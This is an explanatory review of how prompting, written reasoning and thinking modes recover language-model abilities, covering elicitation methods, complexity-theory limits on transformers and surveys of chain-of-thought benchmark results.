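# Which Cognitive Tasks Language Models Recover Through Prompting, and Where Recovery Fails

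## What it means to recover an ability by prompting

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing. It answers a question by producing a likely continuation of the text it receives, called the prompt, and the answer depends heavily on that text. The same model may fail a question in one wording and answer it correctly in another, or fail when it must answer at once and succeed when it first writes out some reasoning. *Elicitation* is any method of getting a model to show an ability it already has. It is best known from mathematics and programming, but whether prompting can reveal an existing ability is also a question for recall, analogy, planning, judgement and reasoning about what other people believe.

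A puzzle from early 2026 shows elicitation working. Someone wants to wash a car at a car wash a short distance away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there, but most chat assistants recommended walking. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this question twenty times with each of several prompts. Given only the question, the model never recommended driving. It recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials when Jo told it to act as an expert adviser and write down the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order, a formula from job-interview coaching. With the adviser role but not the formula, it never recommended driving. When Jo replaced the formula with background facts, including that the car was in the driveway, it recommended driving in only 6 of 20 trials.

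Counting has been much harder to recover through prompting, although it looks easier. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models a row of identical letters separated by commas and asked how many there were. Every model with a clear result counted exactly up to some length, after which its accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths. The median limit was 50 letters and the highest was 627. In the 77 models whose written reasoning could be switched on and off, reasoning used 224 times as much text, but the median change in the limit was zero. Some individual models gained or lost a great deal. Dai and Fan argue that a note such as "forty so far" helps only if the model can find the fortieth letter again, and nothing marks that letter in a row of identical ones. They found no prompt that beat the bare one, but they acknowledge that they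 tried few. Apart from switching reasoning on, they only placed long neutral text before the question.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When tokens are drawn at random, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

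In direct answering, the model gives its answer at once. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) says that a model prompted for an answer quickly provides one, "any answer". In a chain of thought, the model writes intermediate reasoning first. It computes what follows partly from that reasoning, so an early line can steer the conclusion. In Jo's trials, for example, the model's "Task" line was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and about getting the person there in the 3 failures.

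Researchers first produced chains of thought by prompting. Around 2022, worked examples with their steps written out raised one model's score on school arithmetic problems from 16% to 47%, and adding "Let's think step by step" also helped on many problems. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer without being prompted to. The training typically uses curated examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. Many current models also have a thinking mode, a setting that switches this reasoning on or off in the same underlying model. Comparing one model with the setting on and off isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing two different models.

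### The families of elicitation

The sample lines below refer to an invented story in which someone moves Anna's keys while she is out of the room.

| Family | What changes | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instruction | A general request for reasoning | "Let's think step by step." |
| In-context examples | Solved problems come before the question | "Tom slept while his ball moved; he looks in the old place. Now Anna: …" |
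| Scaffold | The prompt prescribes particular steps | "First list what each person saw, then say where Anna will look." |
| Reminder | The prompt points to something easy to overlook | "Keep in mind that Anna was out of the room." |
| Repeated sampling | The same prompt runs many times | "Where will Anna look?" (20 runs, most frequent answer wins) |
| More thinking time | A larger allowance of reasoning before the answer | "Think for as long as you need." (usually a setting) |

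Repeated sampling and extra thinking time use more computation and can leave the prompt's wording unchanged. Taking the most frequent of many sampled answers, known as self-consistency, typically raises chain-of-thought scores by 10 to 20 percentage points on the arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems that van Duijn and colleagues review. In practice, the families overlap. Jo's formula is a scaffold, but a scaffold that also mentioned where the car was would be partly a reminder.

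Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. All six families leave the weights unchanged, so the resulting behaviour must come from what the model already had and what the prompt contains. We can't conclude this after fine-tuning, because the extra training may have brought out a dormant ability or taught a new one. How to tell these two apart is still unsettled, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for doing so.

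### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between a speaker's knowledge of a language and their use of it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, adapt this distinction to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student who cheats may perform well without competence, and a student who knows the material may panic and perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily suggest that a language model succeeded without competence, but seldom consider that a model that fails may still be competent.

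A model may therefore fail a test for several reasons. It may lack the ability, or the test may be difficult for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. For example, a model asked about the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as three chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the resulting error to a limit of perception and draws no conclusion from it about reasoning. A model that answers directly may also have too little computation for the problem. For factual questions, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) calls a fact the model never stored an "empty shelf" and a fact it stored but failed to reach a "lost key". Both produce the same wrong answer on an ordinary quiz.

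Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define the difference between exhibiting a capability and possessing it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt that does not itself provide the capability. If the test is whether the model can translate French words, the prompt can tell it to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary. As they acknowledge, this definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a better prompt may exist that nobody has found.

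A proof can occasionally show that no prompt will recover an ability, which failed tests cannot do. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that hosts the word-guessing game. The host must pick a secret word and answer guesses consistently, but a standard chat interface discards the model's private reasoning after each turn, so each reply depends only on the visible conversation. Suppose that conversation fits both "cat" and "cot", and the player guesses the letter A. The correct answer is yes if the secret is "cat" and no if it is "cot". Because the visible text is identical in both cases, the model's probabilities for its reply are identical too, and they cannot be right for both words. Rewording the prompt does not help as long as the secret stays out of the conversation. Carrying private notes from turn to turn restores consistency, so the defect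 lies more in the interface than in the model.

A correct answer can also be misleading. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can answer "drive" because it recognised that the car must be at the car wash, or simply because it favours driving. They built 100 pairs of everyday problems in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the right answer. In the car-wash problem, for example, the errand might become buying a gift card. All ten models they tested on the pairs chose the cautious option when it was unnecessary more often than they missed a real requirement. Testing them only on problems with the requirement would therefore have overstated their ability.

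### Four outcomes of a changed prompt

*Recovery* is a rise in performance, caused by elicitation, towards a level that independent evidence indicates the model can reach. Jo has some such evidence. After the model failed the bare question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question is leading, as Jo concedes, but the corrections suggest that the model had the relevant connection available. Jo's study has no version in which walking is right, so a general push towards driving could account for part of the gain. The "Task" lines make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

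*No change* is common, and averages can hide it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil-first model, compared direct answers with other prompts on 40 problems. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the total from 14 correct to 17, less than the gain of 6 set in advance as meaningful. Arithmetic word problems rose from 3 to 11 correct out of 12, but logic, ordering and sequence problems did not improve. The totals imply that the other 28 problems together fell from 11 correct to 6.

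That fall looks like harm, though on so few items it may be noise. Li and colleagues found a clearer case when they told the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the problem was unavailable. It then chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often on problems that didn't call for it, while its accuracy on problems with a real requirement hardly changed. Thinking mode can also hurt performance. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under complex constraints, most models improved with thinking on, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 did not. In one case, with thinking off, Claude Opus 4.6 repaired a failed search by adjusting its settings; with thinking on, it changed several settings at once and never found the answer. Surrounding text can also make a prompt less effective. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports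 that Jo's formula scored 100 out of 100 by itself on the later Claude Sonnet 4.6, but between 0% and 30% inside long prompts of the kind used in commercial products.

The remaining outcome is *a gain from supplied information*. The French–English dictionary is the clearest example. In a problem about how to move a couch, telling a model that the couch is far too heavy to carry raises scores, but it doesn't show that the model would have thought of the weight on its own. Jo's facts about the parked car fall between supplied information and a reminder, since a reader would take most of them for granted.

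A higher score alone does not show that a prompt has recovered an ability. Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models: a step-by-step instruction, a request to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and a request to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve comparisons they registered in advance showed a reliable improvement in telling the paired problems apart, and that improvement was small. On their older, unpaired benchmark, listing the conditions had seemed to be an effective fix, raising the share of problems that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. The benchmarks differ in both format and scoring, so the difference in results can't be attributed to a single cause, but the paired result deserves more weight as a measure of whether the model noticed the requirement.

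### A simple measure of recovery

Results on different tasks are hard to compare in raw points. One fraction helps, and it is this reference's own bookkeeping, not an established statistic:

share recovered = (elicited score − plain score) / (reference score − plain score)

Suppose a model scores 40% with a plain question and 70% with a scaffold, and independent evidence indicates that it can reach 90%. The scaffold has recovered (70 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.6 of the gap. A scaffold that lowered the score to 30% would give a value of −0.2.

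The share depends heavily on the reference score. Replacing the 90% reference with a perfect 100% lowers the share to 0.5, even though the model's performance hasn't changed. Using a weaker model's score of 60% raises it to 1.5, which makes no sense because a share can't exceed 1. If the reference score comes from a prompt full of helpful facts, the calculation treats the supplied information as hidden ability. And when the reference score is close to the plain score, the denominator is near zero, so small chance differences in the scores can change the share greatly.

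Guessing also distorts the measure. On questions with four options, chance is 25%. Plain, elicited and reference scores of 24%, 30% and 32% give a share of 0.75, yet with 100 questions all three are about what blind guessing would produce. Scores below chance can mislead too. If a model scores 10% on walk-or-drive questions, 50% after a reminder and 90% at its best, the formula gives 0.5. But guessing would also score 50%, so the reminder may only have stopped the model from favoring the wrong answer. In a real example, Jo's 6 out of 20 with added facts is far above zero but still below the 10 expected from guessing.

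### Whether an answer is reachable at all

A model that fails once may succeed on the tenth attempt. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. With p = 0.05, a single attempt succeeds 5% of the time, ten attempts contain a correct answer 40% of the time, and fifty attempts 92% of the time. An ordinary one-answer test would record this model as almost always failing.

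*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses this measure to find which problems a model can solve at all, not how useful it is in practice. If a correct answer appears among 128 samples, the unchanged model could already produce it, so a prompt that makes it frequent has not necessarily added anything. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that raises accuracy on a single attempt but reduces the number of distinct problems the model solves over many attempts, because rare correct answers no longer appear.

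A model can score well on pass@k by guessing, because one correct answer in k attempts is enough. Ten random guesses at a yes-or-no question will include the right answer 99.9% of the time. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) found that an untuned model reached a perfect pass@k after 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers. They propose counting the problems a model solves in at least a chosen proportion of its attempts. For example, one model might solve every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on single attempts. With ten attempts, the first model's pass@k rises to 99.9% and the second's stays at 50%. If a problem counts as solved only when at least 80% of attempts succeed, the first model scores zero and the second still scores 50%. This reliability count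 is the safer guide for most of the tasks considered here, because many psychological tests offer only two or three answers. Both measures require a way to recognise a correct answer, which dilemmas and creative writing do not provide.

Several kinds of evidence help show which abilities prompting recovers. Theory can identify problems for which written steps should matter. Surveys of published results show how widespread the effect is, but they mix many models and prompts. Experiments taken from psychology test particular mental processes, including some that deliberation disrupts in people. Comparisons within one model isolate the effect of a prompt or a thinking mode. Human or machine judges can score work that has no answer key, but their own preferences influence the scores. Researchers can be sure of the right reference score only for models they have built with a known hidden ability.

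## What theory predicts about written reasoning

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The first layer receives the text as one list of numbers per token. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, and a small network then processes each list separately. After the last layer, the final token's list determines the probabilities for the next token.

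All the tokens in a prompt can go through a layer at the same time. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of work before it produces a token, and a longer prompt adds work to each round without adding rounds. If a problem takes 200 rounds, each needing the result of the one before, the model can't work through them in a single pass, so it has to find a shortcut or guess.

Writing a token relaxes this limit. The result at the top layer becomes a token, which the next pass takes as input at the bottom, so what the model had worked out by layer 80 is available again at layer 1. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. With 100 written tokens, a chain of dependent operations can be about 8,000 rounds long instead of 80. But each token carries at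 most about 17 bits, because it is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The model can also use the internal numbers it computed for earlier tokens, but results from the upper layers reach the lower ones only through written tokens.

### Five objects and six swaps

Suppose boxes 1 to 5 hold a red, a blue, a green, a yellow and a white ball, and someone swaps the contents of two boxes six times. Which ball ends up in box 1? With the state written down after each swap, the work looks like this:

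| Boxes swapped | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | red | blue | green | yellow | white |
| 1 and 2 | blue | red | green | yellow | white |
| 2 and 3 | blue | green | red | yellow | white |
| 1 and 4 | yellow | green | red | blue | white |
| 3 and 5 | yellow | green | white | blue | red |
| 2 and 4 | yellow | blue | white | green | red |
| 1 and 3 | white | blue | yellow | green | red |

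Each row depends only on the row above it and one swap, so a thousand swaps would take longer, but no single step would be harder.

Without the rows, one can trace the answer backwards. Box 1 got its ball from box 3 in the sixth and last swap, box 3 got it from box 5 in the fourth, and no earlier swap involved box 5, so the ball is white. But the fourth swap matters only because the sixth involved box 3. A model that answers at once can't identify which earlier swaps matter until it has worked through the later ones.

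A faster way is to merge neighbouring swaps. The first two together move the ball in box 2 to box 1, the one in box 3 to box 2 and the one in box 1 to box 3. The model could merge the third swap with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth in the same round, and then merge the results. Six swaps take three rounds of merging, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. The number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

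Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to combine rearrangements of five objects. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy was usually about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. Accuracy was much higher when the models wrote out the partial results first, especially in models with few layers.

### What a given number of steps makes computable

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources they need grow with the length of the input, n. Its standard model of parallel computation is the circuit, a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. In the three circuit classes below, the number of gates may grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of n.

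- AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. Such circuits can't even tell whether most of their input bits are 1.
- TC⁰ adds majority gates, which test exactly that. The depth is still fixed.
- NC¹ limits each gate to two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n. Merging swaps in pairs fits here.
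- L covers ordinary step-by-step computation with very little working memory, roughly enough to keep a few bookmarks in the input.
- P covers everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is strictly larger than AC⁰, but no one knows whether any later class in the list is strictly larger than the one just before it. The regular languages are another family of problems, whose members fall at different levels of the list. A machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve any of them by reading the input once. Swap tracking with five balls is a regular language because the balls have only 120 possible arrangements.

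*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what idealised transformers can compute. The table below assumes a fixed number of layers and internal numbers whose precision grows with the logarithm of n. Its rows use slightly different idealisations of attention.

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
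| About log n | Still nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves several of these results by showing how a model can record the history of a step-by-step computation in written tokens and then read it back. Li, Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can simulate a circuit by writing about as many tokens as the circuit has gates. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for two kinds of school math problem, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. As the problems grow, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve them directly unless it becomes impractically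 large, whereas one of constant size can solve both by writing out the derivation. This proof also rests on an unproved conjecture about the classes above.

In the second row of the table, log n is about ten for a problem of 1,000 tokens. The theorem concerns growth, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from any particular ten tokens. It does imply that a short preamble won't be enough for long serial problems, because the written reasoning has to grow roughly in proportion to the problem's length.

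### The conjecture behind the separations

The claim that written steps make new problems solvable depends on some problem lying outside TC⁰. For swap tracking, that means assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they were equal, some transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five balls through any number of swaps in one pass. The assumption is needed only for five or more objects. With four or fewer, an idealised transformer can provably track the swaps in one pass, because the rearrangements form a simpler kind of algebraic group, called soluble. Nor is it needed for transformers whose internal numbers have constant precision. These can solve only problems in AC⁰ when they answer at once, and Li, Liu and colleagues show that with enough written steps they can also solve problems outside it.

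The conjecture was still neither proved nor refuted in late 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) states it as an assumption, and in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. A proof doesn't look close. In slides from April, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) call it a big open problem whether TC⁰ contains all of NEXP, the very large class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Proving the strongest form of the claim that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would settle that question too, because NEXP contains swap tracking.

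Unproved conjectures can still turn out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which many other hardness results had assumed, as the theorist Lance Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The results on transformers don't use that hypothesis. In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication, but Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

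If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, current models would probably behave no differently. A one-pass method for swap tracking would then exist, but it might need far more layers than any model has, and training might never find it.

### Filler and bridges

In the theorems, written steps help because they allow extra serial computation. At least two other explanations make different predictions about what happens when the content of the steps changes.

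One possibility is that any additional tokens help, regardless of their content. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on two artificial number puzzles. In one, the model had to decide whether any three items in a list added to zero. The models solved instances with a row of meaningless dots before the answer that they could not solve when answering immediately. The dots held no information about the puzzle, so the benefit must have come from the computation at their positions.

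This poses little challenge to the theorems, because the dots are the same for every puzzle and the model can process them all at once, as if they were part of a longer prompt. The dots let the model do more work in parallel, such as checking a different triple at each dot, but they don't add rounds of computation. Filler therefore can't take a transformer out of TC⁰, and if the conjecture holds, it can't make five-object swap tracking solvable at every length. The models also needed special training to use the dots, including examples with written steps that could run in parallel. Ordinary models lack this training, so there is little reason to expect dots to help them on these puzzles. Whether dummy text helps a large model recall a stored fact is a separate question.

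The other explanation is that written steps connect facts the model learned separately. Its training data may state in one place that a composer was born in a certain town, and in another that the town is on the Danube, but never link the composer to the river. If the model is asked directly about the composer and the river, it has no learned association to use. If it first writes down the name of the town, it can use the associations it did learn, from composer to town and from town to river.

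Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) tested this in *Why Think Step by Step?* They trained small transformers on data from artificial networks of linked variables. Each training sample showed only a few variables that were close together in the network. They then asked the models about pairs of variables that had never appeared in the same sample. The models' estimates were more accurate when they first generated values for the variables in between. This advantage depended on the training samples being local, and direct answers were about as good when related variables had appeared together in training.

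Such a chain can be very short. The composer question has one intermediate step, which an 80-layer model has more than enough rounds to compute, so the expressiveness theorems give no reason to expect the model to fail. If written steps help on two-fact questions, that is therefore better evidence for bridging than for extra serial computation. Replacing the steps with dots should remove the benefit under either explanation, but replacing them with true statements about the wrong town should distinguish both explanations from an effect of length alone.

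### Having the capacity and using it

Merrill and Sabharwal caution that their positive results don't imply that a transformer can learn to use intermediate steps effectively. The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* has four levels: values set once, values that can be overwritten, values updated from themselves (such as adding 5 to x), and swaps. Transformers trained on the first level failed on longer sequences, although a simple idealised transformer can solve that level at any length. Commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI handled the first two levels well, but their accuracy on the other two dropped sharply as sequences got longer, to near zero on the hardest problems. The order of difficulty roughly fits the theory. It is less clear which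 levels a transformer should be able to solve in one pass, because that depends on how one idealises the precision of its arithmetic.

Written steps can also go wrong. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, gave models puzzles that require a series of moves from one arrangement to another. GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed at least 10 moves, 34% at 30 moves and under 10% beyond 50. If each move carried the same risk of error, 78% at 10 moves would imply about 47% at 30 and 29% at 50, so the actual decline was faster. Guo and colleagues attribute this to attention tracking the state less reliably as the text grows. But the model must also find the moves, which gets harder as more are needed, so tracking errors may not be the only cause. Prompting for longer reasoning added only 0.8 percentage points.

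The length of a chain of thought doesn't show how much serial work the model is doing. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that length often reflects how closely a problem resembles the training data rather than how much computation it needs. It also cites a finding, consistent with the theorems, that reasoning models use about as many of their layers as the models they were trained from, so their gains come from the longer text rather than from deeper computation per token.

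Most psychological tasks don't fit neatly into a complexity class. A class describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, and a story about Anna's missing keys has perhaps six events and two characters. Any fixed set of such stories is in AC⁰, since a circuit could store all the answers. If a scaffold helps with a story that short, it probably does so by pointing the model to the right information or connecting two pieces of it, rather than by making up for a shortage of rounds.

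### Four predictions

With those limits in mind, the theory and the mechanisms behind it suggest four things to look for in the experiments.

1. *Tasks with long serial dependence should respond to written steps.* The benefit should increase with the number of dependent updates, and the reasoning should have to get longer too. Filler of the same length should not be a substitute. This prediction has the strongest theoretical support, but it assumes that the model has learned to carry out each step reliably.
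2. *Matching by overall similarity should not respond.* Attention can compare an item with many examples at once and blend the results, so there is no queue of operations for written steps to relieve. Judging whether a string of letters resembles earlier strings from an artificial grammar may be a task of this kind. No theorem guarantees this, since a trained model might make the comparison badly in one pass and better in several.
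3. *Facts the model never learned cannot appear.* Written reasoning can combine known facts, rule out options and improve a guess, but it can't supply the birthplace of someone the model has never read about. An apparent exception would suggest that the model had stored the fact after all, could infer it, or was lucky.
4. *Stimuli that words describe badly may suffer.* A verbal description of a face or a texture leaves out most of the detail. The model can still consult the original, so harm should occur only when the answer comes to depend on the description instead. This is the most speculative of the four, and it concerns how trained models distribute their attention, about which the expressiveness theorems imply nothing.

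## Surveys of published results and broad benchmark comparisons

If written reasoning helps mainly by adding serial computation, it should help most on problems that require many dependent operations and help little on other problems. Results from the first years of chain-of-thought prompting broadly fit this. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain-of-thought prompt with direct answering on the same model and test. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets.

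Chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. In the other categories, which include commonsense, encyclopedic knowledge, reading and text classification, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. Sprague and colleagues don't count this gain as a success, because a chain of thought uses much more computation than a direct answer. Spending the same computation on several direct answers might have done as well.

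They then ran their own comparison of 14 models on 20 datasets. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None was a reasoning model, so the results describe an earlier generation of models.

| Category | Example of a task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | School word problems | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | Deductions in formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
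| Knowledge | Exam questions in many subjects | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | Murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Commonsense | Where one finds magazines beside other printed works | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

Of the 182 model-dataset pairings in the last three categories, only 59 showed an improvement that passed a strict statistical test, and 26 of those were on two broad exams, MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 8B had similar average scores with four common wordings of the request for step-by-step reasoning.

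### Where the exam gains came from

The best predictor Sprague and colleagues found of whether an exam question benefits from written reasoning was an equals sign in the question or the model's response. About 40% of MMLU-Pro cases had one, and these cases accounted for 89% of the gain in the median model.

The pattern on MMLU is weaker than the paper's summary figure of "as much as 95%" suggests. Questions with an equals sign in the text or response accounted for between 10% of the gain (Llama 2 7B) and all of it (Qwen 2 7B), with a median of about 62%. The gain was still strongly concentrated in these questions, since they made up only a tenth of the total. But 1.8 points of GPT-4o's 4.2-point gain came from questions without an equals sign in either place. Whether an equals sign appears also depends partly on what the model did, because a model that writes an equation has already started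 to calculate.

A further experiment separated planning from execution. The model first wrote a short computer program as a plan for solving a word problem. It then gave the answer at once, worked through the plan in writing, or passed the program to a Python interpreter. GPT-4o mini scored as follows:

| Method | School word problems | Same problems with larger numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.8% | 12.3% |
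| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3% | 17.4% |
| Plan, then written steps | 92.0% | 51.5% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 94.2% | 52.2% |
| Plan, then Python | 90.5% | 70.4% |

A plan helped little when the model had to answer immediately afterwards. Most of the gain came from carrying out the steps, as the theory of serial computation would predict. With larger numbers, the interpreter carried out the steps more reliably than the model. On FOLIO, a test of logic in ordinary language, the external solver had no such advantage, partly because a quarter of GPT-4o mini's translations into formal logic failed to run.

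Sprague and colleagues infer that commonsense questions gain little because they require little execution. This is plausible, but their experiment covered only mathematics and formal logic. It didn't test whether a plan helps a model work out what a character believes or which of two duties matters more.

### What the averages conceal

The survey's categories don't correspond to mental abilities. It groups analogies with syllogisms, so the 6.9-point gain for logical reasoning doesn't show whether analogies improved. It classifies keeping track of changing objects, which resembles a working-memory task, as symbolic. One of the larger gains outside mathematics and logic was on MMLU's moral scenarios, but each question requires verdicts on two scenarios in a single answer. Writing the verdicts down separately may have helped the models combine them without improving their moral judgement. The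 knowledge category also mixes recall with calculation, and later direct tests of recall found gains that the category's average would not predict.

An average near zero can also hide large effects in opposite directions. Qwen 2 72B gained only 0.9 points on soft reasoning, but its results on the eight datasets in that category varied widely:

| Dataset | What the model has to do | Change with chain of thought |
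|---|---|---|
| MuSR murder mysteries | Identify the likeliest killer | +16.4 |
| MuSR object placements | Say where a character would look for an object | +16.0 |
| LSAT logical reasoning | Assess short arguments | +2.2 |
| LSAT analytical reasoning | Arrange people or things under rules | +0.8 |
| LSAT reading comprehension | Answer questions on a passage | −0.8 |
| BiGGen Bench | Write open-ended responses | −5.6 |
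| MuSR team allocations | Assign people to jobs they suit | −8.8 |
| MuSiQue | Combine several facts | −12.7 |

Several of these datasets have only a few hundred questions, so the smaller changes may be noise, though the larger ones are less likely to be. Scores on object placements improved in 12 of the 14 models, by 22 points in GPT-4o. However, this is only one of many belief tasks, and later work varies reasoning effort on such tasks directly.

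The team-allocation results also depended on the model and the prompt. Without an example, written reasoning lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score from 66.8% to 65.2%. With one solved example in the prompt, it raised the score from 63.6% to 89.2%. Gemini 1.5 Flash went from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 36, while Qwen 2 72B still lost about 10. Sprague and colleagues regard this dataset as an exception and suggest that the example made a complicated final step clearer. If so, the example may have supplied part of the method, in which case not all of the gain is recovery. The results do show that "think step by step" can fail to improve performance on a task where another prompt improves it greatly.

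Some tests were too easy or too hard to show whether reasoning helps. GPT-4o answered 98.1% of an easy science test correctly without reasoning. On GPQA, a very hard science test with four options per question, every model scored between 18% and 28% with either prompt, about what guessing would produce. Neither result is evidence that reasoning is useless for science questions.

### Models that reason without being asked

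By mid-2025 many models wrote out their reasoning by default, which left less for a prompt to change. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times with a request to think step by step and 25 times without. With the request, models without built-in reasoning improved modestly on average, especially those that didn't already work in steps, but their answers became more variable. Reasoning models gained very little and took 20–80% longer. The newsletter *Prompt Engineering, Summer 2026* (2026) gives the gains as 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for its o4-mini.

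The score without the prompt already includes the benefit of whatever reasoning the model does by default, so these small gains don't mean that reasoning has become less useful. An experimenter has to switch off the default reasoning to measure its benefit.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests how a thinking mode affects models' accuracy on easy questions. Its easy set includes 1,327 general questions from 72 fields, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre rod is. Each question was kept only if a separate model answered it correctly eight times out of eight. Thinking raised average accuracy on these questions by 3.7 points in the smallest of five Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and changed it by between −0.1 and +0.9 points in the other four. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that there is limited evidence that thinking significantly harms accuracy in these models,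 although the models typically used well over a thousand reasoning tokens per question across the easy set.

The questions were so easy that thinking could lower accuracy much more than it could raise it. The small changes in accuracy are therefore fairly good evidence against widespread harm on simple factual questions, though they don't rule out harm on particular ones. Aggarwal and colleagues generated 128 responses per question to find cases where thinking reliably lowered accuracy. In one of their examples, a model asked who sang "Thank U, Next" considered Ariana Grande, the right answer, but eventually settled on Lady Gaga.

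Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt with thinking already on barely changed accuracy across the Qwen3 models, which went from 96.7% to 96.4% on the easy set and from 43.1% to 43.2% on a hard set. Telling the models not to overthink cut the reasoning on easy questions by 23% with no loss of accuracy.

Turning on thinking made a much larger difference on the hard set, which contains mazes, Go problems, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Qwen3-14B rose from 14.0% to 52.4%. But Aggarwal and colleagues chose these tasks because a small model with thinking on did much better on them than a far larger model with thinking off. The gain shows how much reasoning can matter on such tasks, but not how common they are.

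More reasoning doesn't help on every difficult test. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) tested 15 small open models on six benchmarks. They compared thinking models with instruction-tuned models, which learn to follow requests but get no special training in long reasoning. They report that instruction-tuned models can do better on benchmarks such as the logic test LogiQA2, where it is enough to recognise the logical form of an argument quickly.

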